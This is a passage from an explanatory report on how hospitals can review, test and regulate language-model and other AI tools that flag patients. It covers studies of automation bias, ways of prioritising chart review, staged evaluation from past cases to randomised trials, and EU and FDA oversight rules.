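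Radiologists may have been more willing to overrule the AI when nobody could later hold the disagreement against them. A hospital can't simply delete the tool's output, because it needs the output to count errors. But it can promise reviewers that it will use disagreements to fix the tool, and keep that promise.

Software can also give reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The output was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, and by 7.2 over seeing just a diagnosis.

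Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the model's reasoning helped radiologists spot its mistakes. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed it 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list of options looks complete. The reasoning therefore helped radiologists catch errors more than the list did, but no more than a diagnosis alone. Part of its advantage came from the model being more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% of cases compared with 75% when it didn't. In cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

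Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can raise trust but can lead clinicians to accept incorrect recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures showed the basis for the advice.

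A quotation from the chart is a better kind of reason to show the reviewer, who can check it against the source. It can still mislead, since the tool picks the sentence that supports its answer and may leave out a heading such as "Family history" on the line above. The list should show the sentences around the quotation and the date of the note, link to the original, and include any passage that counts against the match.

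### Warnings about doubtful answers

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up their earlier trial of partly wrong advice in Pakistan by testing a way to make physicians more careful. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

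Three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the color of the light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (range 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence that a warning can help, but it doesn't show which part of the warning worked, because the same physicians got both the stated accuracy and the light. The planted errors may also have been easier for the three models to detect than the errors a language model makes on its own. Models trained in similar ways can miss the same errors, in which case the light would be green even though the recommendation was wrong.

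Whether a warning is worth the interruption also depends on which result it accompanies. Fang and colleagues tested software that warns radiologists when other models' readings of a head scan differ from the main model's. When the main model had found bleeding, warnings helped at every disease rate they examined. When it had found none and bleeding was rare, the false warnings often outweighed the benefit.

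The same would happen on a candidate list. Suppose a warning catches half of the invented tool's misses but also goes off for 5% of the patients the tool was right not to flag. If 100 of 1,000 patients are eligible, the warning catches 5 misses and raises 36 false warnings, or about seven for each miss it catches. If only 10 are eligible, the ratio rises to about 80. It makes more sense to put warnings on the flagged patients and audit a random sample of the others.

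### Who is responsible?

Hospitals often tell clinicians that they remain fully responsible for any decision they make with AI. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether statements like this affect accuracy. In their 2026 trial, 96 physicians in China each diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's advice and could revise their answer if the two disagreed. The four groups differed only in what they read about responsibility:

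| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 50% | 0.38 |
| "Dynamic" | 72% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no clear difference. Equal sharing made physicians' confidence match their accuracy much less well, and may also have made them less accurate. Liu and Wu attribute the dynamic version's success to reminders about responsibility when the physician and AI disagreed.

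Each group had only 24 physicians, and a 12-point gain from changing a few sentences is surprisingly large. The researchers recorded their plan in advance but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. Another team should repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on the size of the effect. Until then, a hospital loses little by replacing a general disclaimer with a question that appears when the clinician and the tool disagree, such as "Which part of the chart rules this patient out?"

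### Choosing which charts to review

Reviewers who can't read every chart should start with those where the tool is most likely to be wrong. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find these charts using records from 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The task was to count each patient's separate courses, or lines, of treatment, because the number often determines whether a patient can join a study. At every change of drugs, GPT-5-mini judged whether a new line had begun.

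The method groups similar drug changes and keeps track of how often clinicians reverse the model's judgement in each group. With *n* for the number of similar judgements that clinicians have reviewed, *e* for the number they reversed and *q* for a starting estimate of the error rate:

Chance that a judgement is wrong = (*e* + 4*q*) / (*n* + 4)

If the starting estimate of the chance of error is 20%, counted as four judgements, and clinicians have reversed 6 of 10 similar judgements, the estimate rises to (0.8 + 6)/(4 + 10), or 49%. The method multiplies the chances that each of a patient's judgements is right, and clinicians first review the patients for whom this product is lowest. After each round, the method updates the estimates and gives the model the clinicians' decisions as examples.

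Oni and colleagues simulated this using decisions that clinicians had already made. They counted how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of all patients were both unreviewed and wrong on at least one judgement:

| How the next patients are chosen | Share reviewed to reach 5% error |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
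| Most likely wrong, based on clinicians' reversals | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors because it rated 96% of its judgements at least 8 out of 10. Clinicians' reversals of those judgements were more informative because errors clustered. Drug changes involving a transplant were 8.7% of the total but accounted for 34% of the errors.

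A hospital could not stop at 44.6%, though, because it wouldn't know the true error rate. It would have to continue until the method's own estimate fell to 5%, which happened after clinicians had reviewed about 56% of patients, when the actual error was 2.1%. An estimate based on the model's confidence didn't reach 5% until they had reviewed 84%. The method still saves a lot of work, but the gap between 56% and 84% is a fairer measure of the savings.

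The method also depends on clinicians correcting the model when it is wrong. If they accept its mistakes, the estimated error rate falls and the method sends them fewer of the charts they most need to see. Having clinicians read a few randomly chosen charts without the model's answer would help to reveal this problem. For a candidate list, the safest way to use the method is to decide which charts get a second reader or which unflagged charts get read at all. Skipping the review of a flagged patient is reasonable only if acting on a false flag does little harm.

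### Workload, test charts and reasons

Long lists can undo the benefit of a more sensitive tool. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and reported that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work and disrupted it. Suppose a hospital lowers the tool's threshold, raising its sensitivity from 90% to 94%, but the longer list tires reviewers, who now confirm 85% of the eligible patients they see instead of 90%. The hospital then finds 80% of its eligible patients, down from 81%, and has more charts to read.

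Hospitals can detect alert fatigue by putting the charts in random order and comparing the share of patients that reviewers confirm at the start and end of the list. Without fatigue, the two shares should be about the same. If the share is lower at the end of the list day after day, the list is too long for one person. This test doesn't work if the list is sorted by risk score, because later patients are less likely to be eligible anyway.

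Test charts, which are past cases with known answers mixed in with the real ones, show whether reviewers still catch errors. They also give reviewers prompt feedback on whether they were right, which ordinary work rarely provides. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this feedback matters. It reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI, only 10 of which had told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, but when they got both, it tended to do better.

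This evidence supports test charts only indirectly, because none of the studies compared people who got feedback with otherwise identical people who didn't. Reviewers who see too many test charts become more alert than usual, which makes the results look better than everyday practice. An invented patient in the live record could also end up with a real appointment. The hospital should tell reviewers that test charts exist, use only a few, and keep them inside the review screen.

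Reviewers should also record why they disagree with the tool. At Stanford, such reasons pointed to rules missing from the tool. A short menu covers most cases: wrong fact, outdated note, missing criterion, criterion met but the patient doesn't need the service, or other.

If rejecting a patient takes four clicks and accepting one takes only one, tired reviewers will accept more patients. Accepting should take as much effort as rejecting, for example by having the reviewer mark the passage that shows the patient is eligible.

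### Does a human check help when the tool is better?

If the software is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer could make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

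The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the same kind of AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the software.

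Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many weren't medical. Newer work hasn't overturned the finding. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as physicians working with it. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, gives a sensitivity of 83% for readers alone, 88% for readers with AI and 89% for AI alone, though only three studies tested readers with AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on a range of tasks. With AI help, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

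A human check can help only if the reviewer and the tool make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10 charts in 100. The reviewer could in principle correct all 10 of the tool's errors if the two are wrong on different charts, but none if they are wrong on the same ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals count these overlaps on their own cases before they rely on a human check. Its researchers knew of no hospital that had published such a count for a language model.

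How the hospital combines the tool's and the reviewer's answers matters even when they make different mistakes. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared an AI system with one emergency physician on chest X-rays from 920 patients. The two made partly different errors, and combining their findings raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. Reviewing a candidate list has the opposite effect, because a patient goes forward only if the tool selects them and the reviewer agrees. This removes false alarms but also excludes some eligible patients.

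The check is therefore worthwhile if the needless consultations it prevents outweigh the eligible patients it loses. Suppose reviewers reject 171 of the invented tool's 180 false flags and 9 of its 90 correct ones. They prevent 19 needless consultations for each patient they lose, so the check is worthwhile unless missing a patient is worse than 19 needless consultations. If a better tool raised only 9 false flags, the same reviewers would prevent fewer than one needless consultation for each patient lost, and the hospital would probably do better to skip the check unless a false flag led to something dangerous.

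Stanford is somewhere in between. Its physicians rejected 203 flagged patients, about 30 of them wrongly, so they prevented roughly six needless consultations for each eligible patient they rejected. A hospital that considers missing one eligible patient worse than six needless consultations should make it harder to reject a patient, or have a second clinician review the rejections.

### What European law requires

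Hospitals may have to keep the human check, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Strong and colleagues summarise this as a duty to design and deploy systems so that people can monitor them and intervene to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

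These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those uses include systems for triaging emergency patients. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that device makers lobbied unsuccessfully to meet the requirements through medical device law alone. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may be exempt.

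Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the human check must catch. Reviewers could have a button to overrule the tool and almost never press it, so a hospital needs its own evidence that the check works.

### A protocol for 40 candidates a day

Suppose the hypothetical tool flags 40 patients a day, of whom about 13 are eligible. It leaves another 108 patients unflagged, one or two of whom are eligible. Two clinicians share the review, spending ten minutes on each chart.

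| Charts | Number a day | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with label and evidence shown | 35 | 350 |
| Flagged, with label hidden at first | 5 | 50 |
| Unflagged, chosen at random, with label hidden at first | 5 | 50 |
| Test charts | 2 | 20 |
| Second readings of rejected patients | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 52 | 520 |

Each clinician works for about four hours and twenty minutes. Two of the nearly nine hours in total go on checking the process, which is expensive, and a hospital that can't spare them should cut the second readings last. The day runs as follows:

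1. The tool runs overnight and saves its output before anyone records an opinion. The software puts patients who need a decision that day at the top and the rest in random order.
2. For most flagged patients, the reviewer sees the criterion, the quotation in context, the date of the note and any evidence against a match. A warning appears only if the tool's answer is doubtful.
3. For the ten charts with hidden labels, the reviewer answers first, then sees the label and can change the answer. The software keeps both answers.
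4. The reviewer opens the original note and chooses Yes, No or Unsure. A Yes requires marking the supporting passage, and a No requires a reason. An Unsure goes to the other clinician.
5. The other clinician rereads five of the patients who met the written criterion but whom the first reviewer judged not to need the service, without seeing the first answer. If the second answer is Yes, the patient goes forward.
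6. Any chart that nobody has read by mid-afternoon goes to the clinician on duty with the label "not reviewed", so that nobody mistakes it for a No.
7. At the end of the session, reviewers see the answers to the two test charts. One is an eligible patient, and the other is a false flag with a persuasive quotation.

The second readings target the kind of rejection that Stanford's physicians most often got wrong. At Stanford's rates, about 10 of the day's 28 rejections would be of this kind. If reviewers wrongly reject one eligible patient in ten, and nearly all of those errors are of this kind, second readings of five such rejections a day would recover about one patient every two days.

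After 20 working days, the hospital will have 20 test charts of each type. If reviewers catch 15 of the 20 false flags, their true catch rate could be between about 51% and 91%, so a month of testing can reveal only a serious problem. Measuring the tool's sensitivity to within five percentage points requires a random sample of about 900 unflagged patients' charts, which would take nine months to collect.

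The hidden labels give an earlier signal. By the end of the month, reviewers will have given a first answer on 100 flagged patients without seeing the label and on 700 with it. If they say Yes much more often with the label, the quotations are either helping them find real conditions they would have overlooked or leading them to accept false flags. A difference of less than about ten percentage points could be chance. If the difference is larger, a third clinician should reread some of the accepted charts without the tool's output to find out which is happening.

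## How should the tool be tested before it is used on patients?

A hospital can test a tool in five stages, each closer to ordinary care than the last. It starts with past cases, then runs a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients but the people treating them can't see its output. The hospital then studies clinicians using the tool, launches it on a limited scale and carries out a randomised comparison.

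The table gives a size, a pass mark and a reason to stop for each stage, worked out for the invented tool from earlier sections. The tool has a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. One patient in ten is eligible, and clinicians find 55% of eligible patients without the tool. The hospital wants a sensitivity above 80% and can review 300 charts per 1,000 patients.

| Stage | Size | Pass mark | Stop if |
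|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 1,000 charts, about 100 eligible | At most 12 eligible patients missed | The tool misses more than 45, as clinicians do |
| Silent trial | 1,000 live patients | At most 300 flags | One clinic's records don't reach the tool |
| Clinicians with the tool | 10 reviewers, 100 charts each | Reviewers find more eligible patients than they do unaided | They find fewer |
| Limited launch | 200 patients, about 20 eligible | Most confirmed patients get the service in time | The tool misses 6 of the 20, or a patient comes to serious harm |
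| Randomised comparison | 1,800 patients, about 90 eligible in each group | More eligible patients get the service | An interim check shows clear harm |

The hospital should write down the pass mark for each stage before that stage begins. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its researchers decided in advance that it had to exceed a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. Reported sensitivities for ophthalmologists in similar conditions ranged from 33% to 73%, so passing meant detecting more disease than they did.

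### Past cases

Testing the tool on past cases shows whether it can recognise eligible patients in this hospital's records, at no risk to anyone. Clinicians label a run of consecutive charts without seeing the tool's answers. If the charts include 100 eligible patients and the tool passes by missing no more than 12, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% passes about 80% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% passes less than 3% of the time. A tool that misses between 13 and 45 may be worth repairing, but the hospital then needs different charts to test it again.

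Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested five OpenAI models on 232 past operations, with a target of 90% agreement with expert labels. Four models reached 94% to 96%, but GPT-4o-mini reached only 71%. The team chose o3-mini, partly for its speed, cost and availability. They finalized the prompt before launch, so all the results from live use come from the same prompt.

The 96% agreement for o3-mini is less trustworthy, because the team had refined the prompt on the same cases. The last of those cases dated from April 2025 and the tool launched in September, so the hospital could have tested the finished prompt on four more months of operations.

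Agreement with experts is also a risky pass mark, because it depends on the proportion of patients who are eligible. GPT-4o-mini found only 23% of eligible patients and flagged no ineligible ones. In a clinic where one patient in ten is eligible, it would agree with the experts 92% of the time and pass. Setting separate pass marks for sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem.

The physicians and the models also may not have worked on quite the same cases, which makes the comparison between them less reliable. The physicians' published figures (75% agreement, 55% sensitivity and 100% specificity) can all be correct only if about 56% of their cases were eligible, whereas the same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives 38%.

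### Why Stanford's specificity fell

The four models that passed had specificities between 0.95 and 0.99 in development. In live use, o3-mini's specificity was 0.74.

More than half of the drop in specificity from 0.95 comes from the verification bias described earlier, not from how the tool performed. Correcting for that bias raises specificity to about 0.87.

The reference standard also changed, from whether a patient was eligible to whether the hospitalist expected to co-manage them. Flagging a patient whose diabetes the surgeons could manage alone might count as correct in development but as a false alarm in use.

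Of the 203 apparent false alarms, 149 came from physicians' stricter view of complexity, exclusions missing from the tool or unreliable data. If all 149 were counted as correct, specificity among the answered cases would be 93%, close to the development figure. This correction overlaps with the one above, so the two can't be added. Tuning on the same cases probably also contributed, but measuring how much would require a separate test set.

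Anyone setting a pass mark also has to decide how to count doubtful labels before seeing the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever method looks better. Counting Maybe as a flag, as the team did, gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 74%, while counting it as a Negative gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 79%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals that rely on a vendor's tests skip even the first stage. The best-known example of the risk is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, supplied by the records company Epic to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published in 2021 by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reported an AUC of 0.63 in an independent test on 38,455 hospital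 stays.

At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of stays and caught a third of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The most damaging result is that the model added little to ordinary care. It picked out only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it, according to the news site STAT. A later Michigan study of the original model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found that it ranked patients little better than chance when judged only on predictions made before clinicians had begun testing for sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that clinicians were already worried. A hospital testing any warning tool should therefore count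 only the warnings that arrive before staff act.

Karraz and Shahin conclude in their 2026 review that most systems with high accuracy on past records have not brought equivalent benefits in live use.

### The silent trial

A silent trial tests the tool on records as they look on the day, with notes missing and schedules still changing. It shows how many patients the tool will flag, whether the data arrive in time, and how accurate the tool is on unselected patients. The invented tool should flag about 270 of 1,000 patients, and chance alone would rarely push that above 300. If it flags more than 300, the tool or the patients probably differ from what the hospital expected.

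Wang and colleagues report no silent trial at Stanford, where the tool went from being tested on past cases to producing a list that hospitalists could see. A short silent trial would probably have exposed the missing exclusions. The tool flagged roughly 80 patients a week, and about 11% of the flagged patients for whom physicians gave a response fell under those exclusions. Two weeks of output hidden from clinicians would have included about 17 such patients, enough for someone to notice the pattern.

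A silent trial is also the hospital's last chance to measure what share of eligible patients clinicians find unaided, because no clinician has yet seen a flag. With 100 eligible patients, the hospital can estimate this share to within about ten percentage points.

Hiding the tool's output creates an ethical problem if the tool flags someone in danger whom nobody has noticed. For a sepsis tool, a clinician outside the ward could check the flags every few hours and telephone the ward when a patient needs urgent care. This slightly spoils the measurement, but leaving the patient untreated to protect the data would be indefensible. For a tool in a less urgent service, a check at the end of each day is enough.

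### Clinicians with the tool

Neither of these stages can show what reviewers will do with the output. Karraz and Shahin point out that two equally accurate systems could lead to entirely different results because clinicians respond to them differently. McCradden and colleagues compare software to a drug, which helps only at the right dose and in the right patients. By that reasoning, a hospital should test the tool together with its instructions, staff and procedures.

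For a candidate list, the study needs to measure how often reviewers confirm eligible patients whom the tool flags (*r1*) and how often they find those it doesn't flag (*r0*). The formula in the second section still needs these two numbers. If reviewers confirm 85% of the eligible patients the invented tool flags and find 35% of the others, the hospital finds 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 80% of eligible patients, well above the 55% reviewers find without the tool.

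The first two stages will have turned up about 20 eligible patients whom the tool missed. The study needs their charts because it can't detect omission errors if it includes only flagged charts. Ten reviewers can each read all 20, mixed with 80 other charts, and see the tool's output for half of the 20. That gives 100 readings with the output and 100 without, roughly enough to detect a fall in *r0* from 55% to 35%. This number of readings is a minimum, because readings by the same person or of the same chart aren't independent.

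Company studies vary considerably in size. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, lists one in which 24 readers assessed 238 chest X-rays and another in which 10 readers assessed 54 brain scans. Stanford trained its hospitalists with online modules, handouts and demonstrations by colleagues, but Wang and colleagues compared the tool alone with physicians alone and did not test the two together.

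### A limited launch

In a limited launch, a few reviewers use the list in practice while staff keep finding patients the old way. This tests the steps that follow the software's output. McCradden and colleagues cite research on Sepsis Watch, another sepsis warning system, which worked largely because nurses pressed the treating teams to respond. A hospital that copied the software without the nurses would have had an untested system.

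At this stage a second person should read every chart, so that misses are found quickly. If the tool misses 6 of the first 20 eligible patients, the hospital should stop and investigate. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would trigger this rule about 1% of the time, compared with 87% for a tool with a true sensitivity of 60%.

A small pilot can keep a hospital from launching a tool that works badly. Before Stanford built its current tools, it tried two others that wrote summaries. Shah and colleagues report that two-thirds of the summaries written for a clinic were usable, but only one in eight of those written for nurses changing shift were. The trial with nurses involved six evaluators, so little was lost when the tool failed.

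A lack of reported harm after launch is only limited evidence that a tool is safe. Wang and colleagues reported no patient safety events associated with SCM Navigator in its first six months. If staff had noticed and reported every event, zero events in 6,193 cases would put the true rate below about 1 in 2,000. But staff who see a complication have little reason to connect it with the tool's failure to flag the patient.

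### A randomised or stepped comparison

Only a comparison group can show what would have happened without the tool. At Stanford, half of the patients whom physicians confirm as candidates for surgical co-management go on to see the service, but some would have seen it anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes before and after launch. This would provide some evidence, but changes in staffing, case mix and surgical practice could also affect outcomes.

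A hospital could show reviewers the labels of randomly chosen patients only, but reviewers might apply what they learn from one patient to the next. Randomising days or wards reduces this problem. In a stepped design, all wards start without the tool and switch to it in random order, which suits a hospital that intends to install it everywhere.

A trial needs about 90 eligible patients in each group, or more if it randomises wards, to detect a rise from 55% to 75% in the share who get the service. Showing that patients do better takes far more. Suppose the service cuts complications from 20% to 15% among patients who get it. With the tool, 20 more of every 100 eligible patients get the service, so the average complication rate among all eligible patients drops by one percentage point, from 17.25% to 16.25%. Detecting that drop would take about 22,000 eligible patients in each group. A single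 hospital can test whether the tool gets more patients to the service, but for complications it needs partners or good earlier evidence that the service works.

### When developers decide against a trial

The Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), developed in Singapore, estimates the risk of death for people arriving at an emergency department. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, by Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, reports that SERP predicted deaths accurately in two studies of past records. SERP's developers then decided not to run a randomised trial before launch. They judged a trial infeasible because the score interacts with clinical judgement, which complicated the blinded arm, and considered evaluating SERP during use instead.

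Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues defend this plan. Emergency departments are already overcrowded and slow, so patients also face risks while a hospital waits for better evidence. They recommend treating the launch as part of a health system that keeps learning from its own results.

The argument justifies not waiting for a perfect trial, but it doesn't show that randomisation was impossible. Triage nurses have to see a score to use it, so they can't be blinded, but researchers can still randomise shifts or hospitals and measure deaths, an outcome that depends little on who records it. The LungIMPACT trial of chest X-rays, for example, randomised days. Obstacles such as nurses applying what they learned from the score when they no longer have it make a stepped comparison between hospitals more attractive than a comparison between patients.

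Evaluating the tool while it is in use is defensible if the hospital has completed a silent trial, keeps a comparison group and decides in advance what would make it stop. If every department starts using the tool on the same day, the hospital loses its comparison group of patients cared for without it, and probably can't get one back. A score for urgency also makes the evidence ambiguous, because when a patient with a high score gets faster treatment and survives, nobody can tell whether the score was wrong or the treatment worked.

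### What US regulators require

The manufacturer does some of this testing. In the United States, software that flags urgent scans is a medical device. The FDA's 2020 order requires the manufacturer to specify the tests beforehand and prove that triage is effective, for example by showing that clinicians review flagged scans sooner. The test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups to estimate accuracy in each, and the label must describe situations in which the software may fail. The order doesn't require a randomised trial or evidence that patients do better.

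Makers apply through a route called 510(k), in which FDA assesses whether a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For one category of triage software, FDA's *Product Classification* describes effective triage as an AUC above 95%. That is a high standard for ranking scans, but it doesn't measure how many flags will be correct at a given hospital. RAPS lists a tool for collapsed lungs that FDA cleared based on a test of 619 chest X-rays, 139 of them positive. The tool's sensitivity was 94.2% and its specificity was 90.8%. Three in four flags in that test were correct. At a hospital where 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct.

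These rules still apply. In October 2025 a petition asked FDA to exempt some detection and triage software from this review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The company behind it, Harrison.ai, wanted experienced manufacturers to be able to manage the risks themselves. FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code over several years, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong, since they may not know the true diagnosis until after the patient has come to harm. In September 2026 FDA cleared triage software for ten findings on abdominal scans by the same route, according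 to Hall's *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (2026).

Software that reads notes instead of scans may need no FDA review at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software falls outside the legal definition of a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

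1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as notes, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

FDA considers the fourth condition unmet when a decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. It intends to enforce device rules for software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, but not for software that predicts long-term cardiovascular risk from ordinary patient data. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA would probably be lenient with a tool like SCM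 Navigator, which quotes from notes the day before surgery, but not with an emergency score like SERP.

The fourth condition works better for flagged patients than for the rest. A reviewer can check the quotation behind an Affirmative, but a missed patient's chart may have no reviewer. FDA's guidance mentions errors that occur when software fails to prompt anyone, yet the exemption relies on a clinician to judge the recommendation. The guidance does recommend that exempt software describe its data and validation results in plain language and show when an expected input is missing. The hospital has to check those results because nobody at FDA does so before launch.

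### Reporting standards

Researchers have also agreed on checklists of what to report in studies of such tools. STARD-AI (2025) extends an older checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers using it should report where the data came from, how they divided it between development and testing, which version of the software they tested, and how they looked for bias between groups. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live care. For these, researchers should report how clinicians used the tool, whether their use changed with experience, what errors occurred, and whether anyone modified the software during the study. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

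These checklists are standards for reporting, so a weak study can meet them in full. A paper that states the tool was tested on the same cases used to develop it has met that part of STARD-AI. The checklists help a hospital mostly by making such weaknesses easy to find before it buys a tool.

### Testing after launch

A tool that passed every stage can fail later, because the records, the patients or the model can change. Shah and colleagues describe three kinds of checks at Stanford:

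- For system integrity, the software logs errors, delays and the number of records processed. Staff also periodically extract the records of some benchmark patients again, to find out whether data have stopped arriving or clinicians have changed how they write notes.
- For performance, clinicians say whether they agree with the output.
- For impact, staff track what happens next. For example, 20% of the patients whom users confirm from the hospice list go on to inpatient hospice care.

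The checks have gaps. Stanford installed its patient-transfer tool before it was collecting feedback consistently, so that tool has no performance figure. Reviewers can also come to agree with a tool more often because they have stopped checking its picks carefully.

When a company updates or retires a language model, Stanford reruns its benchmark of past cases with expert labels. This would catch a collapse like GPT-4o-mini's, but it could easily miss a smaller decline because the 232 cases seem to include only about 90 eligible patients. In development, o3-mini found 91% of them and GPT-4.1 found 86%, a difference of four or five people. A better test is to run the new model silently beside the old one and have clinicians read the charts on which the models disagree. If the models agree on 95% of 1,000 patients, clinicians would have 50 charts to read. The ordinary audits have to continue,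 because both models can still miss the same patient. Manufacturers of regulated devices can agree in advance with FDA on which changes they will make and how they will test them, as the agency recommended when it refused the petition.

The benchmark can also deteriorate. Shah and colleagues keep it up to date by adding clinicians' answers, but those clinicians had seen the tool's label. If Stanford added all 1,077 answers for SCM Navigator to the original 232 cases, 82% of the benchmark would come from people the tool could have influenced. Suppose the old model and the physician both overlooked a patient's arrhythmia. The benchmark would count a new model's correct detection as a false alarm, and so favour models that repeat the old one's mistakes. The hospital should mark which labels came from clinicians who had seen the tool's output, and use only the other labels to choose between models.

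Successful treatment corrupts labels in another way when the tool predicts something that care can prevent. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and a tool flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60. If treatment saves half of those 40, only 20 flagged patients deteriorate. The tool's positive predictive value seems to drop from 40% to 20% and its sensitivity from 67% to 50%, although it is as accurate as before. A model retrained on these records would learn to rate patients like the 20 who were saved as low risk, and might stop flagging them.

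This is less of a problem for a list based on existing conditions, because a patient with diabetes still has diabetes after seeing a hospitalist. For warning tools, the hospital should record who was treated because of a flag, and should not count the flag as a false alarm just because the patient recovered. Hiding a few flags at random would give cleaner data, but that is acceptable only where a missed warning does little harm. Where it could do more, the silent trial may provide the last outcomes unaffected by the tool.

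## Do patients do better when these tools are used?

A tool can pass every test described so far without making any patient healthier. Suppose it flags a surgical patient whose heart failure the surgeons had overlooked. The hospital has found one more candidate, which is the easiest result to count. The flag may then lead to faster action, such as a hospitalist seeing the patient before the operation instead of three days after it, then to changed treatment, such as a new dose of a heart drug, and finally to better health, such as an avoided complication. Each result can fail to follow from the one before. Stanford, for example, has evidence that its tool finds more candidates, but has not yet compared how patients fare with and without it.

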